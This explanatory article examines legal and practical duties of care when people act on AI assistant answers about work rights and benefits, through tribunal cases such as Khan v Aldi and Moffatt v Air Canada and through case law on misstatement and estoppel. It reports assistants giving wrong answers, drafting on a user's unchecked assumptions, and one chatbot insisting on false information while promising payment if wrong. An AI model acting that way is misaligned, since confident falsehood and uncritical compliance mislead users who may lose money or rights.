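# Duty of care when people will act on an AI answer about work or benefits

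## What happens when someone acts on an AI answer about a right

AI assistants are conversational programs built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many companies and public bodies now run their own. People ask them whether they can claim a benefit, challenge a dismissal or take extra hours, and some then do what the answer suggests. They may lose money, or a right they could have kept by filing a form in time, if they follow a wrong answer or ignore a correct one.

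A "duty of care" is what an adviser owes to the person who will act on the advice, and the phrase has two senses. In law, it means a duty that a court may enforce by making a careless adviser pay. It can also mean a standard of conduct for how an assistant ought to behave when a wrong answer would be expensive, whether or not any court would hold its maker liable. The case of an Australian supermarket worker in 2026 bears on the standard of conduct. The tribunal had to decide who should pay the employer's lawyers, and the maker of the assistant was not a party.

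### The Aldi case

The worker started as a store assistant at Aldi on 29 September 2025. At about 4pm on 26 March 2026 Aldi told him it was dismissing him, and at 10:02 that night he lodged an unfair dismissal claim with the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal. These times come from the decision, as reported in *What Khan v Aldi tells employment lawyers about AI legal research* (Tiwari, 2026). A worker can bring such a claim against a larger employer only after six months in the job, and he was three days short.

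The worker had plainly used an AI assistant to write his dismissal claim, because part of its reply was still in the form. CCIWA's *FWC makes stance on AI use in claims following cost order* (2026) quotes the leftover line, which offered a "final clean copy-paste version" that gave the day of writing as the day of his dismissal. Two days after he filed, Fair Work Commission staff told him by email that the Commission might have no power to hear the case, according to HRD's *Worker must pay ALDI's costs after running dismissal claim on AI* (2026). He could have withdrawn then at no cost, because the application fee was refundable and he did not yet owe Aldi anything.

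He went on, and the argument depended on one date. Under section 383 of the Fair Work Act, the six months stop running when the employer gives notice of the dismissal or immediately before the dismissal, whichever is earlier. His AI-written submissions instead counted to the day the dismissal took effect, which they put in April. The mistake is easy to make because the time limit for filing, under section 394 of the same Act, runs from the day a dismissal takes effect.

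On 31 July Deputy President Michael Easton, who was to hear the case, wrote to the worker twice. He quoted the section, explained that 26 March was the date that counted, invited him to withdraw and warned him about costs. In one email he wrote, "there is a very strong likelihood that your case will not win." The worker sent back two more AI-written submissions. *AI dependence results in ‘very rare’ costs order for fired ALDI employee* (Neilson, 2026) reports that in one of them he argued that the conversation of 26 March had left the date of termination unresolved. At the hearing on 5 August the worker conceded the point and dropped the claim. On 19 August Easton ordered him to pay Aldi $1,230.

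Parties at the Commission normally pay their own costs, and Easton called the order a very rare step. The sum was the most that the regulations allowed for six hours of work, and Aldi had spent much more. Easton did not penalise the use of AI, which he described as a drafting tool that can help litigants who use it properly. He was prepared to accept that the worker knew no better until 31 July, but found it unreasonable to carry on after that. He wrote that it was "quite possible" that the worker had adopted AI as a "quasi-legal advisor" and filed its output blindly.

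The finding goes only as far as "quite possible", and a stubborn litigant might have persisted without an assistant. The filings cited real cases, so a check for invented ones would have found nothing wrong. Some of the legal argument was more or less correct, but it addressed the wrong question. Tiwari points out that Aldi's lawyers addressed the same irrelevant date in their first submissions, until the Commission redirected everyone, and that a free page on the Commission's website already had the right date.

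In the same month, Greg Baker, an academic, won the first ruling to apply the federal law on casual conversion (the move from casual to permanent employment). *Academic credits AI agents with assist in historic Fair Work Commission victory* (So, 2026) reports that he gave AI agents part of the credit. Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (2026) reports his win against his university's lawyers alongside the Aldi worker's loss. An assistant that refused all questions about employment law would have saved the Aldi worker $1,230, but Baker would have had to face those lawyers without its help.

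### Why questions about rights are hard

Under many rules about work and benefits, the answer depends on which side of a threshold a person falls, such as six months or an income limit. An Australian employee who earns more than $190,100 may lose access to an unfair dismissal claim, according to *AI Is Flooding the Fair Work Commission With Dismissal Claims* by FairWorkMate, which sells an AI adviser on workplace law. A small error in an AI answer can therefore give the wrong result to people near a threshold, who have the most reason to ask.

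The answer also depends on facts that only the user has, such as what a manager said and when, and users often don't know which of those facts matter. It depends on location too. In *Alyeesha Hall v Matic Transport*, a Fair Work Commission decision from February 2026, a woman who lost her job on 20 August 2025 first applied to the Western Australian state tribunal. She didn't apply to the Commission, the national tribunal, until 24 November, long past the 21-day limit. The Commission found her blameless and extended the deadline.

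The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Using AI for help with workplace questions* gives the example of Sam, an employee who reads a Google AI summary and concludes that his employer is underpaying him. But the summary describes changes to his award (the legal minimum terms for his industry) that have not started yet. Sam loses nothing, because he talks to his employer and they check the Ombudsman's website before either does anything drastic.

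Other mistakes are harder to undo. Branden Deysel used ChatGPT to prepare a claim against his former employer, and it suggested several legal actions for which the deputy president, in a passage that Mondaq reproduces, could "see no basis". According to Shadow AI Watch, an unofficial site, he filed two and a half years late, when the limit was 21 days, and ChatGPT had not alerted him to the limit. ChatGPT can hardly have caused such a long delay, but the deadline was the first thing he needed to know, and someone who asks on day 19 could lose their claim because of the same omission. A worker can usually withdraw an unnecessary claim, but can pursue a late one only if a tribunal allows it. The Aldi worker's decision to file on the night of his dismissal was therefore quite sensible, and the expensive decision was to continue in August.

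### How an assistant produces an answer

The company that makes the model, called the provider, trains it on an enormous body of text that ends on some date. The model learns statistical patterns from that text and writes an answer piece by piece, each a likely continuation of what came before, without looking up a statute. The training data don't include rule changes made after the end date, and the model may blend the slightly different versions of a rule that many countries have. The Fair Work Commission (2026) warned in a draft guidance note that the output may apply the law of another Australian jurisdiction or a foreign country, or law that has since changed.

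Many assistants therefore add retrieval. Software searches the web or a stored library for passages related to the question and gives them to the model to use in writing its answer. This helps with recent law, but it also introduces new mistakes, because an accurate, official passage can describe next year's rules rather than the current ones. Search summaries like the one Sam read work this way.

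An assistant also has written instructions that the user does not normally see. They come from the deployer, the body that puts the assistant in front of users, and might restrict it to one country's law or require it to give a helpline number. Someone who opens ChatGPT directly is dealing with OpenAI as both provider and deployer. FairWorkMate is a deployer with a narrower service. Its *the Applicant v Aldi Pty Ltd* (2026) advertises answers drawn from a library of decisions, with a citation on each, and refers readers to the Ombudsman or a lawyer for their own situation. The user is the person who asks the question and, in the Aldi case, the person who paid. The model lacks any information the user leaves out of the question, unless the assistant asks for it.

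### Terms, and three kinds of request

The examples below all concern one imaginary worker. Her dismissal took effect on 1 June, and she has until 22 June to file a claim.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential action | A step taken on an answer that can gain or lose the user a right, money or a deadline | She signs a settlement that ends her claim |
| Reliance | Acting, or failing to act, because of an answer | She lets 22 June pass because the assistant answered that she had no case |
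| Hedge | Wording that tells the user how sure an answer is or what it depends on | "You qualify if you had worked there six months on the day they told you" |
| Disclaimer | A general notice, the same for every answer, that answers may be wrong or are not professional advice | "AI can make mistakes" at the foot of the screen |
| Citation | A pointer to the source of a statement, which the user can open | A link to section 383 beside the six-month rule |
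| Escalation | Passing the question to a person or body able to check or decide it | The assistant transfers her to an adviser at a legal centre |
| Protective step | An action that preserves a right while someone checks the answer | She files on 20 June and goes on looking for advice |

Over-reliance means following a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Either mistake can be a failure to act, as when the Aldi worker failed to withdraw.

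How much care an answer needs depends partly on what the user has asked for. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes real requests from British users. "Can you talk me through what happens in court" is a general question with a correct general answer. Another user, worried about losing a job offer after asking for adjustments under the Equality Act, asked "can they do that?" This question is about the user's own case, and nobody can answer it well without knowing more about the job, the adjustments and what the employer has said. The third request was for drafting, from a user who had just heard from a bailiff and wanted the chatbot to "write a script for me to say on the phone".

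Drafting may be the riskiest of these services, although Easton's phrase "drafting tool" makes it sound like the most modest. Someone who asks for help with an unfair dismissal form has already assumed that they have a claim, and an assistant that simply does as asked will produce a polished form based on that assumption. The chatbot messages left in the Aldi filings are cheerful confirmations of edits. One began "Got it" and reported an update to the section on the outcome the applicant wanted. Asking for his start date before drafting anything would have exposed the problem.

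### How many people act on the answers

The most direct figure comes from a July 2026 survey of 2,000 UK adults, which Opinium ran for Uswitch, a commercial price-comparison site. Eighteen per cent said they had at some time acted on personal advice from a chatbot without first checking it with anyone else. Among those aged 18 to 29, the figure was 40%. The question covered all kinds of personal advice, and only 8% of the sample had ever asked a chatbot for legal advice. Some of Uswitch's larger claims are based on very few people. Its percentages imply that about 48 respondents lie behind its estimate that 1.3 million adults have lost money through wrong advice.

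JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, ran an independent survey of 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Only 6% of the 233, about 14 people, had used no other source. The average chatbot user drew on 3.7 sources.

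The two surveys measured different things, so that result does not show that the risk is lower than Uswitch's 18% suggests. A person can consult a friend, a search engine and a chatbot about one dispute and still base the decisive step on the chatbot's answer. JUSTICE has not established whether people act on what they read, and plans interviews to find out.

The best independent numbers on how often people act on AI answers concern health. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, estimate that about 14 million US adults have skipped a visit to a healthcare provider after using AI. The survey question, reproduced in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information*, asked about visits that people would otherwise have made, so it measures self-reported reliance. A quarter of Americans had used AI for health information,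 so the 14 million are roughly a fifth of users. Only 4% of users strongly trusted its accuracy, so most of those who skipped a visit were acting on an answer they did not strongly trust.

Experiments suggest that people are somewhat selective about which advice they follow. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues, whose participants reported following an assistant's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, and a study by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. This is less reassuring for questions about rights, because the Aldi submissions gave rather good justifications for a point that did not matter.

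Consultants surveyed 408 applicants to the Fair Work Commission, and roughly 40% had used generative AI to prepare or manage their case. About 77% of those users chose ChatGPT and around 60% relied on a free version, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* (2026). Since 20 October 2026 the Commission has required anyone who prepares a document with such a tool to disclose it and to check that the document is correct and relevant. This rule applies only once someone has decided to file, but Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) reports that the consultants found AI has its greatest influence earlier, while people are deciding whether to claim. Nobody has counted the people whom a wrong answer persuaded not to apply, and a survey of applicants can't include them.

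## When giving information creates a legal duty of care

Someone who fails to claim a benefit because of a wrong answer loses money but suffers no injury. In common-law countries, where judges develop much of the law case by case, courts rarely make a careless person pay for a purely financial loss. The main exception is negligent misstatement, a civil wrong in which carelessly given information causes loss to someone entitled to rely on it. The claimant has to show that the other party owed them a legal duty of care. Judges worked out the conditions for that duty long before AI assistants existed and have hardly begun to apply them to assistants.

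### How the rule developed

In *Glanzer v Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired public weighers to certify the weight of 905 bags and send the buyers a copy of the certificate. The buyers paid according to the certificate, then found that it overstated the weight by 11,854 pounds. Although the buyers had no contract with the weighers, New York's highest court made the weighers compensate them for the $1,261.26 overpayment, because the weighers knew that the buyers' use of the certificate was "the end and aim of the transaction".

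English law reached a similar position four decades later, in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency was about to place large orders for a client at its own risk, and it asked the client's bank, through its own bank, whether the client was financially sound. The client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility", and the agency lost £17,000. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that a careless statement can create liability without a contract if the person making it takes on responsibility for it. The agency lost the case because the bank had disclaimed responsibility. Lord Reid, one of the judges, thought that someone who knows another person is trusting their skill can decline to answer, answer with a clear warning that they accept no responsibility, or simply answer and so accept some responsibility. In *Esso v Mardon*, the Estates Gazette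 reported, Lord Denning took the *Hedley Byrne* principle to cover a professional who gives advice without payment.

The House of Lords limited the duty in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical company, and then taken it over. It sued the auditors, alleging that it had relied on audited accounts that showed a profit of about £1.3 million when Fidelity had really lost over £400,000. The judges assumed that these allegations were true but found that the auditors owed Caparo no duty. The auditors might well have foreseen that a bidder would use the accounts, but the law required the audit to help shareholders exercise their rights in the company, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. Liability for a careless statement therefore requires that its maker know who will receive it and for what specific purpose. Lord Bridge added that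 the court must consider it fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. He admitted that such tests were "little more than convenient labels" and preferred to extend the law step by step, by analogy with decided cases.

Many American courts follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law. The rule, quoted in *Negligent Misrepresentation*, a guide to Arizona law, covers people who supply false information in the course of business, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest, "for the guidance of others in their business transaction". They are liable for losses that result from "justifiable reliance" on the information if they failed to take reasonable care. A second paragraph of the section limits the claim to the person or small group whom the supplier meant to guide, and to the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind.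 The Tennessee Supreme Court has held that the defendant need not be a professional adviser.

Section 552 refers to business transactions, and a benefit claim is hardly one, so the wording could defeat a claimant at the outset. Iowa's courts have been more generous. A school counsellor in the state told a student that a course would count towards his eligibility for college basketball, and he lost his scholarship when it did not. In 2001 Iowa's supreme court allowed the student's claim to go ahead for negligent misrepresentation (the usual North American name for the same wrong), because a counsellor can know exactly why a student needs the information.

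In all these places the claimant has to prove a duty, a false or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. One of its employees later admitted that the chatbot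 had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page, which the chatbot had linked to in its reply. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another, so the link did not protect the airline from liability for the wrong answer.

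Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship as service provider and consumer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt the difference between the full and reduced fares, which he put at C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision carries little weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada made it easier for Moffatt to win by giving the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and by relying on contract terms it didn't produce. Those terms might have changed the result, although Low, replying to Hedley, wondered whether they would be enforceable against a consumer.

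Hedley expected many similar cases. But when Wong, a barrister, later looked for English and other authority in *Chatbots duty of care*, Moffatt still seemed to be the only decision directly on the point. Wong suggests that one reason is practical, since an individual misinformed by ChatGPT would hardly find it worthwhile to take OpenAI to court.

In the absence of rulings, English lawyers can consult a statement on liability for AI harms that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers with government backing, published in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it. The statement does not bind any court, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out, but judges are likely to take it seriously. The taskforce largely agrees with Rivers about deployers. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the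 business's own if the business presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority.

However, Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that the taskforce would look for carelessness in human decisions about design, testing and deployment, not in the output itself. A deployer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could then have a defence when one answer turned out wrong. Air Canada offered no evidence of any testing.

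### Does the provider of a general-purpose assistant owe the duty?

Suppose a woman who looks after her disabled father asks a general-purpose assistant whether she can claim a carer's benefit while working a few hours a week. The assistant wrongly answers that she can't, so she doesn't apply and loses several months of payments before she learns the truth. The company that makes the assistant provides it to her directly, without a separate deployer, so it is the only company she could sue.

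She would first have to show that the company had assumed responsibility for the answer. Wong's argument would help her: if a company markets an "intelligent assistant", its purpose is arguably to provide a service comparable to a human secretary's, and its duty would then cover information of that standard. But according to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks the developer of a model or an application is unlikely to be "making a statement" to the chatbot's users at all. According to Slaughter and May, someone who merely passes on AI output as such, without any knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. Few people who read a ChatGPT answer about benefits would take it for OpenAI's considered opinion.

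She could reply that a company which offers its own assistant to the public is also a deployer, because it chose to let the assistant answer questions about benefits. The taskforce also accepts that a provider may make implied claims about a tool's accuracy or about how it developed and tested the tool. She could therefore make a narrower case that the company misled her through an implied claim about the assistant's quality, rather than through the answer about her benefit. The weakest part of her case is that she would need to find such a claim in what the company had told the public, and a general promise of helpfulness would probably not be enough.

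The Uswitch survey found that some people act on such answers without checking them, and the company could hardly deny it. But general foreseeability is not enough to create a duty. In Caparo, the auditors could foresee in a general way that a bidder might use the accounts, yet they owed Caparo no duty of care. A&O Shearman notes that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty towards an indeterminate class of people, and the taskforce thinks it may be hard to show that a company could foresee one particular use of a model that has so many uses.

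Here the carer has a good answer, because her position is closer to the bean buyers' than to Caparo's. The auditors wrote one report for the shareholders as a body, whereas the assistant wrote its reply for her alone, after she had told it what she wanted to know and why. But no employee of the company read her message. No common-law court appears to have decided whether a company knows what is in a conversation with its assistant, and her argument may depend on that. A judge might also worry about scale, since a model that has one rule wrong can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people. Each would have a separate, fairly small loss, so the class is large but not really indeterminate. A court could still decide that, with so many people affected, a duty would not be fair, just and reasonable.

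Hedley Byrne is a strong precedent for a company that relies on a disclaimer, because two words in the bank's letter were enough to defeat the claim. The taskforce also thinks a provider is less likely to be responsible if it clearly presents the output as AI-generated and says it has not reviewed it. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes the case of a Mr Liang, who asked a general-purpose assistant about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus, insisted that it was right, and told him he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in December 2025, partly because the company had put notices about possible errors on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently on the screen.

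The bank and the advertising agency, however, were both businesses, and English courts have treated consumers differently. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor had valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer. The House of Lords refused to give effect to the disclaimer, because the buyer had in effect paid for the valuation and surveyors knew that buyers like her rarely commissioned another one. Legislation now requires notices to consumers to be fair. Wong similarly argues that it would be odd if a general disclaimer removed all duty from people who give detailed legal advice for a fee. The argument is stronger for a paying subscriber than for someone on a free version. Even the Hangzhou court held that a standing notice is not enough for professional questions that affect a person's safety or property, and that the provider must then give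 a conspicuous warning at the appropriate time and place. A disclaimer would therefore help the company a great deal, but it might not defeat a consumer's claim.

The company might argue instead that no sensible person relies on a chatbot for information about work or benefits. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* lists facts that could matter in an English case, including whether the chatbot was well known to hallucinate (produce plausible but false statements). The Hangzhou court found that Liang could not reasonably rely on the output as a binding promise to pay him. But it is much stranger to believe that a chatbot can commit its maker to paying 100,000 yuan than to believe its answer about a benefit, especially when the companies advertise their assistants as useful for everyday questions.

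What counts as reasonable also changes as the user learns more. The Aldi worker had some excuse for trusting his assistant until the tribunal corrected him, but very little afterwards. English courts can reduce damages for a claimant's own carelessness instead of rejecting the claim. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing it is dangerous and a safer one exists. The carer had no such knowledge, and Mills & Reeve report that courts are less likely to blame non-commercial users.

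Even with a duty and reasonable reliance, she would have to prove that the company was careless. A wrong answer alone would not prove it if courts look at design and testing, as the taskforce proposes. The Hangzhou court asked whether the provider had used the measures that were standard in the industry, and it found that Liang's had. To prove her loss, the carer would have to show that she met the conditions for the benefit and would have claimed it. Damages put her where she would have been without the misstatement, and they do not make a false statement come true. If the assistant had wrongly told her that she did qualify, she could not recover a benefit to which she never had a right, though she might recover wages she gave up because of the answer. (Estoppel, which can stop a party from going back on its word, is a separate rule.)

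Under current case law, she would probably lose. Her chances would be much better against an advice service that had offered carers the same model to answer questions about benefits, because the service would have chosen both the audience and the purpose. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce draws the same contrast, considering liability more likely for developers of narrowly targeted applications than for makers of general-purpose models whose uses nobody foresaw or tested sufficiently.

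### Fiduciary duty and product liability

Liability for negligent misstatement depends on a duty of care. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or solicitor, also owes a duty of loyalty and must not let personal interests conflict with the client's. An assistant could breach a duty of loyalty without saying anything false, for example by steering claimants towards the deployer's paid form-filling service when a free one exists. Courts have not generally treated software companies as fiduciaries. The Court of Appeal came closest in *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), which A&O Shearman cites. It held that the developers of cryptocurrency software arguably owed fiduciary duties to owners who said thieves had taken their coins, because the developers controlled and actively updated the code. This ruling meant only that the claim could go to trial. A company that maintains an assistant has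 similar control over its software, but it does not hold the carer's property or make decisions on her behalf.

Under product liability, by contrast, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. The taskforce thinks that most chatbots fall outside the Act because they are not goods. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that position. The Hangzhou court likewise classified generative AI as a service and applied the ordinary rules on fault.

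The EU has gone further by treating software, including AI systems, as a product under its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive still won't help someone who misses a benefit. It provides compensation for death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Its preamble leaves pure economic loss to other rules and excludes information as such from the meaning of "product". The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the older directive in 2021, when it ruled that a newspaper was not defective merely because it printed wrong health advice that injured a reader who followed it.

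A separate AI Liability Directive, meant to make fault-based claims easier, might have helped the carer more, but the EU dropped it, as Mishcon de Reya note. In Europe she would have to rely on national contract or negligence law.

### What a careful adviser would do

A court decides after a loss whether someone else has to pay for it. A duty of care as a standard of conduct applies earlier, when the assistant answers and the user can still avoid the loss. It also applies to small losses, which the threat of liability gives providers little reason to prevent. Moffatt waited fifteen months for $812.02, and most people who miss a few weeks of a benefit will never sue.

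Legal caution can also lead companies to precautions that do nothing for the user. A&O Shearman advise deployers to disclose that output is AI-generated and may be inaccurate, and to consider how far people should review it. Both are sensible, but a disclaimer costs much less than human review. If an assistant wrongly tells the dismissed worker that she has no case, a general disclaimer may protect the company, but she could still miss her 22 June deadline to file a claim. A careful adviser would ask her for the relevant dates and, if still in doubt, suggest filing in time anyway.

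The law may discourage companies from correcting faults. The taskforce thinks an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has already issued updates to address risks of harm. A company that discovers its assistant is giving out an old income limit for a benefit might therefore slightly increase its legal exposure by correcting the mistake. A&O Shearman doubt this will deter many companies, since leaving a known fault in place makes harm more likely and would look bad if a court did find a duty. A careful adviser would correct the limit anyway and try to warn the people who had already received the wrong figure, though no court has yet required a provider to do so.

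## Who bears the loss when advice about a right is wrong

A person who follows wrong advice from the authority that runs a benefit usually wants the benefit itself, which damages for negligent misstatement can't provide. Estoppel sometimes can, by holding the authority to a statement the person relied on. So can legitimate expectation, a public law principle that can hold an authority to a clear assurance it gave. Both help determine who bears the loss, but neither is a duty of care in the legal sense, because the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

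### Richmond's overtime

Charles Richmond was a welder for the US Navy in San Diego until 1981, when he retired on a federal disability pension because of poor eyesight. He then drove a school bus part-time. Until 1982, pensioners lost this pension only if they earned at least 80% of the current pay for their old job two years in a row. Congress then reduced this to one year.

In 1986 Richmond had the chance to work overtime, and he asked a specialist in the Navy's personnel department how much he could earn. According to the US Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the specialist described the repealed two-year rule and gave him an official form that also stated it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran the pension, had written the form in 1981, when it was correct. Richmond went back in January 1987 and got the same wrong answer. He had earned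 $19,936 in 1986, which was over the limit. OPM stopped his pension on 30 June 1987 and restored it on 1 January 1988, so he lost $3,993.

A federal appeals court ordered the government to pay because it thought that handing out an obsolete form was "affirmative misconduct", which earlier Supreme Court opinions had hinted might justify an estoppel. On 11 June 1990 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion relied on the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, under which money can leave the Treasury only if a statute authorises the payment. Congress had set money aside for pensions "as provided by" the pension law, and that law denied Richmond a pension for those six months, so no court could order the payment, however badly officials had misled him. Kennedy also argued that if estoppel were allowed, officials who disliked a new restriction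 on benefits could tell people that it didn't apply, and their advice would have the force of law.

Richmond couldn't sue the federal government for carelessness either, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue it for many civil wrongs, excludes claims of misrepresentation. His remaining hope was Congress, which can pass a private law to help one person. The Court cited one from the 1980s that waived a deadline in the same pension scheme for someone a personnel officer had misinformed.

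Justice Marshall dissented, joined by Justice Brennan. Marshall argued that Congress assumes officials will run a benefit fairly, so a court may read an exception into the statute for a person whom officials have misled. He relied on *Moser v United States* (1951). The State Department had wrongly told Moser, a foreign citizen, that claiming exemption from military service would not stop him from becoming a US citizen. The Court let him seek citizenship despite the statute because he had not knowingly given up the right. Marshall also thought that a court could refuse to hear the Appropriations Clause argument from a government that had caused the problem, much as courts refuse arguments raised too late.

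Justice Stevens agreed with Marshall that the Appropriations Clause had nothing to do with the case. Congress had already appropriated money for the pensions, and the dispute was only over the rules for paying it. He voted against Richmond anyway, partly because of precedent and partly because Richmond's loss was temporary and his extra wages had softened it. In 1986 Richmond earned about $7,400 more than his average for the previous four years, and that increase was nearly twice what he lost.

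### The farmer and the mother

The precedent that troubled Stevens was *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill* (1947), a five-to-four decision. An agent of a federal insurer told a farmer that his entire wheat crop qualified for insurance, but a regulation excluded reseeded wheat, which made up most of the crop. When the crop failed, the insurer refused to pay for the reseeded part. The majority held that people who deal with the government take the risk that its agents are exceeding their authority, even if the agents don't know it. Justice Jackson objected that a farmer who tried to read every new federal regulation would have no time left for planting.

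*Schweiker v Hansen* (1981) is closer to the questions people now put to AI assistants. In June 1974 Ann Hansen asked a Social Security official whether she could claim a benefit for mothers. After talking with her for about 15 minutes, he wrongly told her that she was not eligible. The agency's manual instructed staff to recommend a written application to anyone who was unsure, but he did not, and she left without applying. When she later learned that she was eligible and applied, the law allowed her only 12 months of back payments. The Supreme Court refused to award her the rest. It said that the manual was an internal handbook without legal force, and that the official's mistake fell far short of the misconduct that might support an estoppel.

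This result is harder to defend than the one in Richmond's case. Congress had decided to stop paying pensioners who earned as much as Richmond, but it had decided that women in Hansen's position should have the money, and she went without it only because a form was missing. An assistant can cause the same loss by telling an eligible person that there is no point in applying, and the instruction in the manual would have prevented it.

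### K's universal credit

An English claimant did much better in *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023). K, whose name the court withheld, is a single mother who works and cares for two disabled sons. She received universal credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Her payments included extra amounts for her 17-year-old son that depended on his being in full-time education, but he was on an apprenticeship, which doesn't count. K had told the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) about the apprenticeship and asked at least three times whether the payments were right. Each time, officials assured her that they were.

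Eighteen months later the DWP told K that it had overpaid her by £8,623.20. According to Public Law Project's *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, which K's own lawyers wrote, the DWP apologised for a "profound lapse in service" but still wanted the money back. It could take up to 15% of her standard allowance each month, a little over £50. At that rate, repayment might have lasted about 14 years.

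According to the case note *Discretion in overpayment recovery*, claimants once had to repay an overpayment only if they had misrepresented a relevant fact or failed to disclose it. In 2013 a change in the law let the DWP recover overpayments of universal credit and two other benefits, whoever had caused them. The DWP may waive a debt, but it refused three times to waive K's. Mrs Justice Steyn ruled in the High Court on 7 February 2023 that the refusals were unlawful because officials had not properly considered how the overpayment arose or whether K had acted in good faith. She also held that recovery would breach K's legitimate expectation.

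Williams's *Overpayments and 'legitimate expectation'* sets out the test's two stages for welfare advisers. The claimant must first show that she could fairly read the authority's words and conduct as a clear, unambiguous and unqualified promise that she was entitled to the money. An assurance doesn't count if the authority lacked the full facts and the claimant was to blame for that. The court then decides for itself, without deferring to the authority, whether it would be fair to let the authority break the promise. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *DWP overpayment waiver scheme unlawful*, K had relied on the promise to her detriment, because she had spent the money and lost the chance to organise her affairs differently. Her son might, for example, have switched to a course that did count. Steyn also took account of K's health, her finances and the years of deductions ahead.

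The DWP argued that its own mistake could not bind it to do what the regulations forbade. Steyn replied that K was not asking for further payments, only to keep the money she already had. The DWP had a discretion to recover that money, not a duty, so it would break no rule by letting her keep it.

That point separates K's case from Richmond's at least as much as any difference between English and American law. Richmond wanted money that the government had withheld. If the DWP had noticed its mistake early and stopped the extra payments, K could not have used its assurances to make it continue them. American rules are also more lenient about money already received. Under Social Security regulations, people who accept an overpayment because the agency misinformed them about the law count as without fault and can usually keep it.

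### How much protection K's case gives

Very few people in K's position escape repayment. In 2020/21 the DWP recorded 337,000 overpayments of universal credit caused by its own mistakes, and it waived about 10 of them. According to the judgment, claimants made only 190 requests for a waiver over three years, and 15 succeeded. Some may not ask because they don't know they can. An official had told K that nobody could reconsider her debt because she had used up her appeals. Steyn called this advice "manifestly unlawful". K went through a complaint, an internal reconsideration, an appeal and the three waiver requests before she reached the High Court. All these figures predate the ruling, and under the DWP's current guidance the cause of an overpayment is relevant to a waiver.

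The Upper Tribunal confirmed that this route is narrow in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* (2025). Judge Butler ruled on 20 June 2025 that the First-tier Tribunal, which hears ordinary benefit appeals, cannot use K's case to stop the DWP from recovering an overpayment of these benefits. In such an appeal, a claimant can dispute only the size of the debt. Someone who wants to rely on an official assurance must ask the DWP for a waiver and, if it refuses, seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. CPAG (2025), a child poverty charity, describes a proven legitimate expectation as "an absolute defence" in its model legal grounds for such challenges, but it is hard to get the case before a judge who can apply that defence.

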